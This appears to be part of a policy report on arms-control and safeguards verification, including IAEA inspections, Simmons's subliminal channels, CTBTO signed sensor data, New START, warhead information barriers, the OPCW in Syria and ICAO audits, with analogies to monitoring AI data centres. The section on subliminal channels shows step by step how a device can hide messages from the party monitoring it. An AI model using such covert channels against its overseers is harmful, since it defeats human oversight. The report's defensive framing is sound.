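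The diverter may also take a little from many containers instead of everything from a few. Removing 0.2 kg from each of 40 containers yields the same 8 kg. The rule then requires a sample of only 12, because falsified containers are now common. But the inspectors need an instrument that can detect a 10% shortfall, since one that only confirms that plutonium is present would miss all 40. Inspectors therefore split their sample, checking many containers quickly for large shortfalls and a few very precisely for small ones.

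These checks work only if nobody can move material ahead of the inspectors. A state could truck the same stock from one plant to another between visits, so that the IAEA counts it twice. To prevent this, inspectors may visit both plants at once. At some fuel plants, the operator instead files figures on receipts, production and shipments every day in a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to compare the figures with the material. The operator therefore has to commit to the figures before learning that anyone will check them.

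The rule also makes a more basic assumption, that N is the true number of containers. If the operator keeps 50 more in an unlisted building, inspectors will find nothing wrong even if they check all 200 listed containers.

### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Inspectors can't stay in every store of nuclear material, so they leave cameras and tamper-evident seals behind. The simplest seal is a single-use device with its own number and markings, joined to a wire loop that nobody can open without leaving traces. More expensive seals send a signal through a fibre-optic loop and record every opening and closing.

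An inspector returning to a sealed container has to examine the seal, how it is attached, and the container itself, because someone could leave the seal intact and cut through the back wall. Cameras and radiation sensors cover places that a seal cannot. Some send their data to the IAEA remotely, with cryptographic protection that lets the agency check whether the data came from its own device.

This equipment maintains continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that the material inspectors measured last time is still there and unchanged. If the record has no gaps, they don't need to measure everything again. This matters most for material that is difficult to reach, such as spent fuel in a welded canister, where the IAEA normally uses two separate devices in case one fails.

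A seal can break by accident or in an emergency, so inspectors who find a broken one measure the material again to check whether any was stolen. They can't use an intact seal to verify the contents of a container they have never measured, because the seal can only keep the contents unchanged until someone measures them.

### Three streams of information

In its yearly evaluation, the IAEA compares a state's reports with its own findings and with outside information, as Krawec describes. The outside information includes news reports, scientific papers, trade statistics, satellite images and tips from other governments. Most of the information the IAEA uses still comes from the state and from the IAEA's own work.

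Comparing these sources is useful because the host state controls some much more than others. It writes its own reports and can prepare for inspectors, but it has little influence over another country's customs records or a commercial satellite. Scientists at a state laboratory may also publish a paper about work that their government never declared.

Microscopic dust is perhaps the best example of evidence that a state can't easily control. Inspectors wipe surfaces with ultraclean cotton cloths, and laboratories examine single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 5% and a particle on a pipe contains uranium enriched to 60%, the state has to explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, such as secondhand equipment that arrived contaminated. Because inspectors can also carry in particles, the sampling team wipes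 its own hands and clothes before it goes in.

Third parties that give the IAEA information, including rival governments, may be mistaken or may want the host state to look guilty. The IAEA therefore has to check a tip against its own findings before relying on it.

### Iraq and North Korea

In 1989 the IAEA told its General Conference that its inspections were mainly meant to confirm that a facility's records were correct. Iraq's secret nuclear programme later showed that such inspections could miss work a state had not declared.

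Iraq was an early party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for weapons at sites it had never declared. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not entered.

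The declared fuel was where Iraq said it was, so the inspectors had done the job they set out to do. But Iraq's declaration was badly incomplete, and the IAEA had no routine way to look for undeclared material. That was a bigger obstacle than the law, since a comprehensive agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state has declared it.

In its initial report to the International Atomic Energy Agency in May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors then took samples at the plant. One form of plutonium slowly turns into americium at a known rate, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was last separated. The samples indicated several separations over several years, and the plutonium did not match the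 waste that should have come from the same fuel.

The United States then supplied satellite images of two undeclared sites near the plant. Both looked like stores for nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, which under the model agreement can extend to places that routine inspections don't cover. North Korea refused, and the following month announced that it would leave the treaty.

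This case supports the IAEA's method more strongly than the Iraqi case counts against it. The state's declaration conflicted with laboratory results and another state's photographs, and within a year the inspectors knew it was false. They couldn't tell whether the missing plutonium weighed grams or kilograms, and the evidence that could have settled the matter was probably in the places they were not allowed to see.

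### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement a state can sign on top of its safeguards agreement. Much of it concerns whether the state has declared all its nuclear material and activities.

Besides its uranium and plutonium, a state with the Additional Protocol has to declare its research on nuclear fuel, its uranium mines, the buildings on each nuclear site, and its manufacture and export of certain equipment. It must make its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, then update it every year and report exports every quarter. These declarations make it harder to run a secret plant, because the state has to account for the ore, trained people and machines the plant would need.

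The protocol also lets inspectors go to any place on a nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection and 24 hours' notice otherwise. Under a right like this, they could have asked to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors can also request access elsewhere, including to places the state has not declared, and wipe surfaces to collect dust.

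These rights have limits. The IAEA is not allowed to check every entry in a declaration routinely, and it needs a reason connected with its task. The host state can ask for "managed access", which lets it cover equipment or keep inspectors out of some areas to protect secrets, provided that they can still do their work. If a state says it can't let inspectors into a place outside its nuclear sites, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them some other way, perhaps at a neighbouring location. A state with something to hide would surely use that clause, but the inspectors would learn something from its excuse.

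When a state has the protocol in force, the IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion". According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, this means that all nuclear material in the state has remained in peaceful activities. Without the protocol, the IAEA normally limits its conclusion to the material the state declared. By November 2022, 134 states without nuclear weapons had ratified a protocol. Signing is voluntary, so the states that most worry their neighbours can stay out.

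### Iran since June 2025

Until June 2025, inspectors were in Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in early 2021, after five years, but the IAEA could still inspect under its safeguards agreement with Iran. The agency had calculated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to the roughly 90% needed for weapons, and 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels.

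Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, a Persian text of which was published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes what followed. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and, at the end of June, decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November.

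Inspectors returned to some sites in the meantime. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* lists the Bushehr power plant, the Tehran Research Reactor and three other facilities in Tehran, all undamaged. Iran did not let inspectors into the bombed sites, where the uranium was last known to be. Since a second war began in February 2026, they have made only one visit, to Bushehr in September.

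The IAEA has lacked continuity of knowledge of this uranium for more than a year. In November it reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. This means the inspectors don't know whether Iran has moved anything. The finding is still serious, because the agency's main job in Iran is to confirm where such material is, and it can't do that for enough uranium to make perhaps ten bombs, by its director general's estimate.

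Iran was supposed to file a special report. Safeguards agreements require one when a state may have lost nuclear material or when something unexpected has happened to seals or containers, and the IAEA has called the report indispensable. In November 2026, JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) quoted Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, as saying that Iran had still provided no information about the material.

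If the inspectors went back tomorrow, they would need to find the uranium and measure it again. Suppose they found 400 kg of the 440.9 kg and Iran said that the other 40.9 kg lay under a collapsed tunnel. The balance equation includes accidental losses, so recording the 40.9 kg as a loss would bring the sum to zero. But nobody could verify the loss without digging, and a state that had diverted the uranium could claim the same loss to balance its accounts.

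Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the first war, according to JNS, and inspectors have never seen it. They have no verified drawings or initial measurements of the plant, so they have no verified record to resume.

Iran justifies keeping inspectors out by accusing the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The US State Department made matters worse by offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Grossi had to write to Tehran that his staff would try to protect confidential information. A state that expects its declarations to be used to choose military targets has a strong incentive to stop making them. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September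 2026. Two months later, the inspectors were still waiting for access.

### The planned agreement with Saudi Arabia

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a civil nuclear agreement that would let the kingdom build American reactors and enrich uranium. It does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. President Biden's earlier plan had included that requirement, according to Khaleej Times' *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). The US Congress has 90 session days to object to the agreement.

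Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It used to be under a lighter regime for states with very little nuclear material, and Semafor's *Saudi Arabia on track to tighten nuclear oversight* described its preparations to leave that regime. The United States and Saudi Arabia have also written a separate safeguards text, which the IAEA's board approved in November 2026, according to diplomats cited in The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*.

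Under this text, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel only at sites it covers. Inspectors can go anywhere on those sites with two hours' notice if they are already there, or 24 hours' notice if they are not. These are the same notice periods as in the Additional Protocol. However, the text does not give inspectors the right to make such visits to places Saudi Arabia has not declared.

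Grossi called the outcome "very satisfactory". In September he had described the Additional Protocol as the "ideal setup", but said that for sensitive activities such as enrichment, his inspectors would have powers very similar to those under a protocol (*Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*, The Straits Times). Alexander Bollfrass, a nuclear expert at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, was much less satisfied. He said the United States was willing, at least in theory, to transfer highly sensitive technology without the oversight one would expect (*US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement*, Africanews, 2026).

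Both men have a point, because they are talking about different risks. If Saudi Arabia misused a declared enrichment plant, inspectors with two hours' notice would have a good chance of noticing. The text offers much less protection against a second, undeclared plant, and the Saudi crown prince has said that his country would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran got one. Evidence of such a plant would probably have to come from satellite images, trade records or another government. The IAEA could then ask for a special inspection, as it did in North Korea in 1993, and Saudi Arabia would have to decide whether to let the inspectors in.

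## How have arms-control treaties obtained trustworthy data from equipment on a rival's soil?

A sensor can stay at a site after inspectors leave and send data every few seconds, as the IAEA's cameras do in some nuclear plants. A government that accepts a rival's sensor may want to hide what the sensor is there to measure, and may also suspect that it measures more than the treaty allows. Some arms-control treaties have had to deal with both problems, and so would an AI agreement that put foreign monitoring devices in Firm A's data centres.

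### Simmons's problem

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear-weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, spent years on this problem. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), he traces it to plans for verifying a ban on all nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground over long distances, so a verifier would want seismometers in the host state.

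If the verifier's seismometer sends its readings as plain text over a line that the host controls, the host can replace the record of an explosion with the record of a quiet day, and the verifier may never find out.

Encryption would protect the verifier from forged data. The sensor encrypts each reading with a secret key, and a host without the key can't produce a false reading that decrypts into something sensible. But the host can't read the data leaving its territory, so it can't tell whether the equipment is sending seismic readings or recordings of radio traffic from a nearby base.

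If the verifier handed over the key after each message, the host could unscramble the message and check it, but any secrets in it would already have been sent. The verifier could not hand over the key in advance either, because ordinary encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble, and the host could use it to forge readings.

The solution is a digital signature over data that everyone can read. A secret key inside the sensor scrambles each reading, and a second key can unscramble readings but can't scramble them. The host receives the second key before the sensor starts work, and uses it to read every message and check that it contains only what the two sides agreed before forwarding it. The verifier knows that the message came from the sensor because the host doesn't have the secret key.

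The verifier also needs a way to recognise a genuine message. In Simmons's example, each reading is 48 bits long (a bit is a single 0 or 1), and the sensor adds sixteen zeros to the end before scrambling it. A message invented by the host would unscramble into 64 more or less random bits. The chance that the last sixteen are all zeros is 1 in 2^16, or about 1 in 65,000.

If the data show an explosion, the host can still tell other governments that the verifier, which built the sensor, knew the secret key and forged the evidence. Simmons's 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* deals with this by linking two or more authentication channels, so that each party contributes a part and has to trust only that part. Nobody can then forge data undetected unless all the parties conspire. Even if the verifier published its own key to cast doubt on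 old readings, the host's part would still authenticate them.

Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensor worked properly and that any cheating would involve altering its data. If the host packs the seismometer in foam, the readings will be useless but will still carry valid signatures.

### A message hidden in the signature

Simmons had also found a weakness that worked against the host. In 1983 he presented it as a puzzle about two prisoners who want to plan an escape but can communicate only through a warden, who reads every message. The warden represents the host state, and the prisoners represent the sensor and the government that built it. According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), the story was a ruse to interest academics in a treaty problem that was still classified.

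Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages used for the count would have carried signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. A leak of only ten bits would have ruined the scheme, because that is enough to identify any one of the 1,000 silos (2^10 = 1,024).

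The simplest leak uses two secret keys instead of one. The host's key unscrambles messages made with either into the same correct reading, so the sensor can use the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. The host reads every message and finds nothing wrong, while its rival learns one extra bit from each.

A signature can hide much more. In a scheme devised by Taher ElGamal, everyone knows a prime number p and another number w. The signer keeps a number u secret and publishes k, the remainder when w^u is divided by p. To sign a reading m, the signer picks a fresh random number r, computes x = w^r (mod p), where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p, and solves this equation for y:

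m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

The signature consists of x and y. Anyone can check it by confirming that w^m and k^x · x^y leave the same remainder when divided by p.

For example, suppose p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7, which makes k = 17, and the reading is 9. The sensor should choose r at random, but it uses 3, the message being smuggled out. Then x = 10 and y = 9. The host checks the signature and gets a remainder of 11 on both sides, so the signature is valid and the reading is correct. But a government that knows u can solve 9 = 70 + 9r (mod 22) and find that r = 3.

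In practice the numbers are hundreds of digits long, and Simmons showed that the hidden message can be as long as the open one. By 1998 he estimated that the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature, enough to identify about twenty silos. The host can't detect the leak by looking at r because it never sees r, and a well-disguised message would look random anyway.

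A host can protect itself by insisting on a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. It can also demand a share in choosing the random number. Both precautions have to be in the design before anyone installs the equipment, so the two sides have good reason to design it together.

### The test-ban stations

The largest working example of signed sensor data is the monitoring network run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. The network operates even though the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has never entered into force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

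The planned network has 321 stations around the world: 170 seismic stations, 11 that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 that detect radioactive particles or gases (Coxhead and Jepsen, *Putting the CTBT into practice*, 2009). Sixteen laboratories support them.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the stations protect their data. The equipment is locked in a vault, cabinet or building with a switch that detects intruders, and the station reports the switch's state to Vienna. A security token at the station generates the keys for signing and checking data, and the station signs each block. The data centre in Vienna and the member states' own data centres can both check the signatures. If a signature fails, the Vienna centre does not use the data to detect explosions.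 Commands to the stations must also be signed, because someone who could order a false calibration could corrupt the data without forging a signature.

A seismic station groups its data into blocks of at most 10 or 30 seconds, depending on the type of sensor. According to Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, primary seismic stations must deliver each block within five minutes. Even if a host country could get around the digital signature, it would have little time to find an inconvenient signal and invent a replacement. A station must pass tests that cover authentication before it officially joins the network.

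Public keys suit a treaty with many members because, if all of them shared one secret key, any government able to check the data could also forge it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation Technologies* (1993) describes an early signing system that avoided this problem. The system numbered each message so that nobody could record the data from a quiet day and play it back during a test. If someone tampered with the box, it destroyed its secret key and went on signing with a backup key, so that an intruder couldn't stop the signed data just by triggering the tamper response.

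*CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) gives much the same rules for newer Sandia sensors, including door switches and motion detectors. Each sensor should sign data at the source, number its messages, and destroy its key if someone tampers with it. Attestation by computer chips also depends on keys inside hardware. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a device known as the Red Box, which was designed to let the host review the data and remove sensitive parts without making the verifier doubt the rest.

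The test-ban stations may also have Simmons's hidden channel, because they sign with ECDSA, a relative of ElGamal's scheme that also needs a fresh random number for every signature. The danger is smaller than it would have been in the missile field, because the stations record signals that all members may see, and because a token that makes its own keys need not reveal them to a foreign government. But a host would still have to trust whoever made the token.

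Member states can obtain the stations' raw data, so they don't have to rely on the Vienna data centre's account of it. An average of more than 30 gigabytes a day passes from the stations to Vienna and from there to governments, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. Sandia's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) warned that the data centre could be a single point of failure. If someone there altered a record, a government with the signed original could show the difference.

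As Coxhead and Jepsen explain, CTBTO staff detect and screen events, and report around 100 a day that may deserve a closer look. Member states then decide for themselves whether anyone has broken the treaty, whereas the IAEA issues its own verdict. The CTBTO's approach protects members from a biased or timid secretariat, but a government without good seismologists has to rely on someone else's judgment.

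Signing data doesn't stop a host from withholding it. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a missile-testing site in northern Russia, several Russian radiation stations stopped sending data for days. The network has some protection against this because most events of interest would reach several stations, including some in neighbouring countries. It detected North Korea's nuclear tests in 2006 and 2009 even though it had no station there.

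If the treaty enters into force, a state will also be able to request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event. At least 30 of the executive council's 51 members would have to approve it. Coxhead and Jepsen think approval would be easier to get than for other surprise inspections, because the request could be based on signed data from sensors that every member had agreed to.

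An AI body could copy the signatures and the open data, but it couldn't rely on physical signals to the same extent. A nuclear explosion sends waves through rock, sea and air whether or not the host declares it. A hidden hall with 8,000 chips uses electricity and gives off heat, but those traces are much weaker evidence because many other buildings leave them too.

### Numbering the missiles

Missiles sitting in silos produce no seismic signal, so the United States and the Soviet Union had to declare them. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which they signed in 1991 and which expired in 2009, they exchanged lists of their long-range missiles, bombers and bases every six months. New START, between the United States and Russia, took effect in 2011. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it set limits for each side of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers,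 and 800 launchers, deployed or not.

New START made the lists testable by giving every missile and heavy bomber a permanent, unique identifier made of letters and numbers. START had used identifiers mainly for missiles on mobile launchers, which are easiest to hide. When one side moved a missile, took it out of service or destroyed it, it had to notify the other, usually within a few days. The two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START.

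An inspector who read the number on a missile could look up the missile's declared location. The declaration was incorrect if it placed the missile at another base, and incomplete if it omitted the number. Serial numbers on AI chips could work the same way. One unlisted chip at Firm A would prove that the list of chips was incomplete, though inspectors would first have to find it.

Each treaty set a yearly quota of inspections. The main ones were as follows.

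| Treaty | Type of inspection | Yearly quota for each side |
|---|---|---|
| START | Comparing a site with the latest data exchange | 15 |
| START | Counting the warheads on a chosen missile | 10 |
| New START | Type One: bases with deployed missiles or bombers | 10 |
| New START | Type Two: sites with only non-deployed systems, such as stores and test ranges | 8 |

New START's smaller total is slightly misleading, because a Type One inspection could do both jobs that START had kept separate.

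For a Type One inspection, the inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice of their arrival in the country and named the base only after they had landed. The hosts then had to stop moving missiles into or out of the base. They declared how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors chose a missile to examine. The hosts covered its warheads to hide their shape, and the inspectors counted the objects under the covers. As with the daily figures from some fuel plants, the hosts had to declare their numbers before they knew which ones the inspectors would check.

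Suppose a tenth of the missiles at every base carried more warheads than the host had declared. Examining one missile would reveal the fraud 10% of the time. Ten such inspections in a year would have a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of catching at least one overloaded missile. Those odds would probably discourage a government that planned to cheat for several years, even though inspectors would examine only ten missiles a year.

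### The end of New START

The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START when they paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The inspections never resumed. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in August 2022, then suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 and stopped providing data and notifications. The United States then withheld its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes that some people were already calling New START a "zombie" treaty because its limits remained but verification had stopped.

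The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines, but they don't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Without inspections, which might have settled the question, the suspicion remained unconfirmed.

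In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but according to the Federation of American Scientists he apparently never replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and that day Trump called for a "modernized" one. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that no negotiations were under way and no legally binding limits remained on either arsenal. According to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, the Trump administration also holds that future arms control must include China.

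Nothing comparable had replaced the inspections and data exchanges when the treaty expired. Each government had to rely on its own satellites and spies, and on whatever the other chose to announce. The technical methods had not failed, but they depended on both governments continuing to let inspectors in. An AI agreement would have the same weakness.

### Measuring a secret object

Counting covered objects doesn't prove they are warheads. If a future treaty required states to dismantle warheads, a host might hand over convincing dummies and keep the real ones. The verifier would want to measure the radiation from each object, but detailed measurements could reveal how the weapon works.

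The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty raised a simpler form of this problem. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the pattern of neutrons around the missile differed.

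Both sides worried that a detector able to measure the energy of the radiation might expose a warhead's design, so they chose one that could only count neutrons. According to the Department of Energy's account, even proposals to disguise the sensitive part of a measurement met with scepticism, because people feared that someone could covertly recover it. Engineers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, later built a gamma-ray detector that was physically unable to distinguish energies. A host can trust such a device more easily than software that is supposed to discard secret data.

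A simple counter can't tell a warhead from another radioactive object, however, so engineers have developed information barriers. A detector takes a full measurement inside a closed box, a computer in the box compares it with agreed criteria, and the only output is a light that shows yes or no. The criteria might be that the object contains plutonium, that the plutonium is weapons-grade, and that its mass exceeds a certain amount.

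The host must certify the box, which means making sure it can reveal only a yes or no. The verifier must authenticate it, which means making sure the light reflects the measurement. A dishonest host could fit a hidden switch that turns the light green for any object, and a dishonest verifier could fit a memory chip that stores the readings. Each side therefore wants to be the last to examine the box. The host also won't let the verifier take the box home after the measurement, because it may still contain secrets.

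One remedy is to build many identical boxes and choose among them at random. With ten boxes, for example, the verifier picks one for the measurement and four others to take home, unused, and dismantle. If the host has secretly altered two of the ten, it succeeds only if one of them is used for the measurement and the other is not dismantled, which has a probability of 2/10 × 5/9, or about 11%. Altering any other number gives the host a worse chance, and with two altered boxes the verifier has a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. These figures assume that dismantling a box always reveals the alteration, which may not be true for computer chips.

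Joint trials have shown that the basic idea works. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian officials an information barrier working on a real plutonium weapon component. Russian scientists built their own version with American support and demonstrated it in 2009. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, designed one together. In their 2009 exercise they swapped roles, so Norway hosted the imaginary weapon and British officials played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium.

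The British and Norwegian teams found that they could build a box both sides understood, and that designing it together gave each side more confidence than inspecting a finished product would have. Authentication remained the harder problem because the host controlled the site and restricted what inspectors could bring in or take away, and researchers are still working on it. Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists differential fuzz testing, which feeds many unusual inputs to a device and looks for responses that differ from those of a trusted one. The method may miss a hidden switch if none of the inputs triggers it.

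### A warhead test without secret data

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a way to avoid collecting the secret. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Their test compares a reference warhead that the verifier accepts as genuine with a second object that the host says is identical. The verifier might obtain the reference by choosing a missile at random on an operational base and having the host remove its warhead.

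A machine fires a beam of neutrons through each object at a grid of detectors. Dense parts of the weapon stop more neutrons than light parts do, so the counts would normally form a picture of its interior. To prevent this, the host loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of that picture.

Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should end up with about 5,000 counts, and a real warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through to one detector. The host loads that detector with about 2,000 counts before the test. If the object is genuine, every detector totals about 5,000 and the verifier sees a uniform image. If the object is a dummy that lets 3,400 neutrons through to that detector, its total is about 5,400. Normal random variation in a count of 5,000 is about 71, the square root of 5,000, so an excess of 400 is very unlikely to be chance. The host must also add the right amount of random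 variation to the loaded counts, because otherwise the scatter in repeated measurements could reveal how many neutrons the warhead let through.

The host could cheat by loading a set of detectors to match the dummy, with 1,600 counts at that point instead of 2,000. To deter this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors before the verifier randomly chooses which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the other object. If the altered set goes behind the reference warhead, its total is 4,600, which reveals the fraud. A cheating host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round, but only about a 3% chance of escaping it through five.

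The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the detectors can store a count without electronics. This removes most of the hiding places that make an information barrier hard to authenticate. Glaser and his colleagues tested the proposal in computer simulations. In 2016, Philippe and colleagues tried it in a laboratory, where it detected differences between arrangements of metal cubes.

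Engineers at Sandia have tried another system, CONFIDANTE. According to R&D World, it also compares objects without revealing their design, but it doesn't need an instrument loaded with secret information, and the verifier can take the measurement in real time. Both methods can show that an inspected object matches a real warhead, but not whether the host has others hidden elsewhere.

### Syria's chemical declaration

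Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate. Inspectors checked the declared chemicals. Other countries helped to ship them out and destroy them, and the last were destroyed in January 2016.

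But Syria had not declared everything. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to look into gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly, adding, among other things, a plant that had made the poison ricin. The team also found traces linked to the nerve agents sarin and VX in samples from a military research site where Syria had declared no nerve-agent work. In April 2017, when Syria was supposed to have no sarin left, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government.

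Syrian officials answered the team's questions for a decade without settling most of them. They said records had been destroyed, or the chemicals in question had been used up before 2013. Such claims are hard to disprove, as would be a claim by Iran that missing uranium lies under a collapsed tunnel. By late 2024 the team had opened 26 issues and closed only seven.

The convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No government has ever used that right, in Syria or elsewhere. The deadlock ended only when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government invited the inspectors in and gave them access to documents and former staff. In 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 sites that Assad's government had not declared might have been involved in the programme.

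## How do other international bodies audit the national regulator itself?

The inspectors in Syria tested a government's claims about particular chemicals and buildings. Some international bodies instead examine whether the national authority behind such claims can supervise firms. Aviation and money-laundering audits do this, and the proposed International AI Organization is partly modelled on them. An audit is less useful if the national authority lies. Two scandals, over Greek budget figures and Russian drug tests, show how outsiders discovered false data and what they needed to prove it was false.

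### Aviation safety

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, began auditing governments in 1999, after accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP* explains that the audits assess a state's capability to oversee safety. The state remains responsible for supervising the airlines.

ICAO divides this capability into eight "critical elements". The average scores below, for 159 states, come from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

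| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | A law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, sites and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system | An authority with enough money and staff, and guidance on conflicts of interest | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Technical staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training | 48.5% | 63.2% |
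| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing | Checks on people and companies before they start work | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Prompt correction of problems, with penalties if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions", based on the treaty that governs civil aviation and on ICAO's more detailed standards. The list used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. The auditors mark each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, and calculate a score called effective implementation:

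effective implementation = satisfactory questions / applicable questions × 100%

Suppose 40 of the questions don't apply to a state because it designs no aircraft. That leaves 750, and if the auditors are satisfied on 515 of them, the state scores 68.7%, which is also the world average.

In an ICAO audit, the state has to supply evidence that it complies. If the auditors can't obtain enough, they mark the question as not satisfactory. Syrian officials could keep telling chemical inspectors that records had been destroyed, but a state that gave ICAO the same answer would get a lower score.

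Every question counts equally, so an outdated manual could lower a state's score as much as a failure to inspect its largest airline. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety, and another for elements 6 to 8, which cover what the authority does in practice. Scores for those three elements rose by an average of about 4 percentage points in ten years, compared with nearly 10 for the first five. In 2024 states scored highest on legislation and lowest on resolving safety issues.

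Before an audit, states answer the protocol questions about themselves online, as ICAO's *How to Conduct PQ Self-Assessment and Submit/Update Corrective Action Plans (CAPs)* (2024) describes. If a state later reports correcting a fault, ICAO can check a new law or written procedure from its headquarters, but other corrections require a team to visit and collect evidence. An AI body could likewise read the invented state's AI law from abroad, but it would have to visit the state to learn whether the regulator's staff had ever been inside Firm A's data centres.

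ICAO acts on some dangerous faults before the next score. It declares a "significant safety concern" when an authority lets someone who doesn't meet the minimum requirements use a licence or approval, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The state gets a short time to respond. If the danger remains, ICAO tells other governments, and after about 90 days it tells the public.

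In 2015, ICAO raised a concern about how Thailand certified its airlines, and Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and recertified its airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017. Other governments, not ICAO, restricted the flights. They could act on ICAO's finding because Thai airlines needed their permission to land.

### Do ICAO's scores measure safety?

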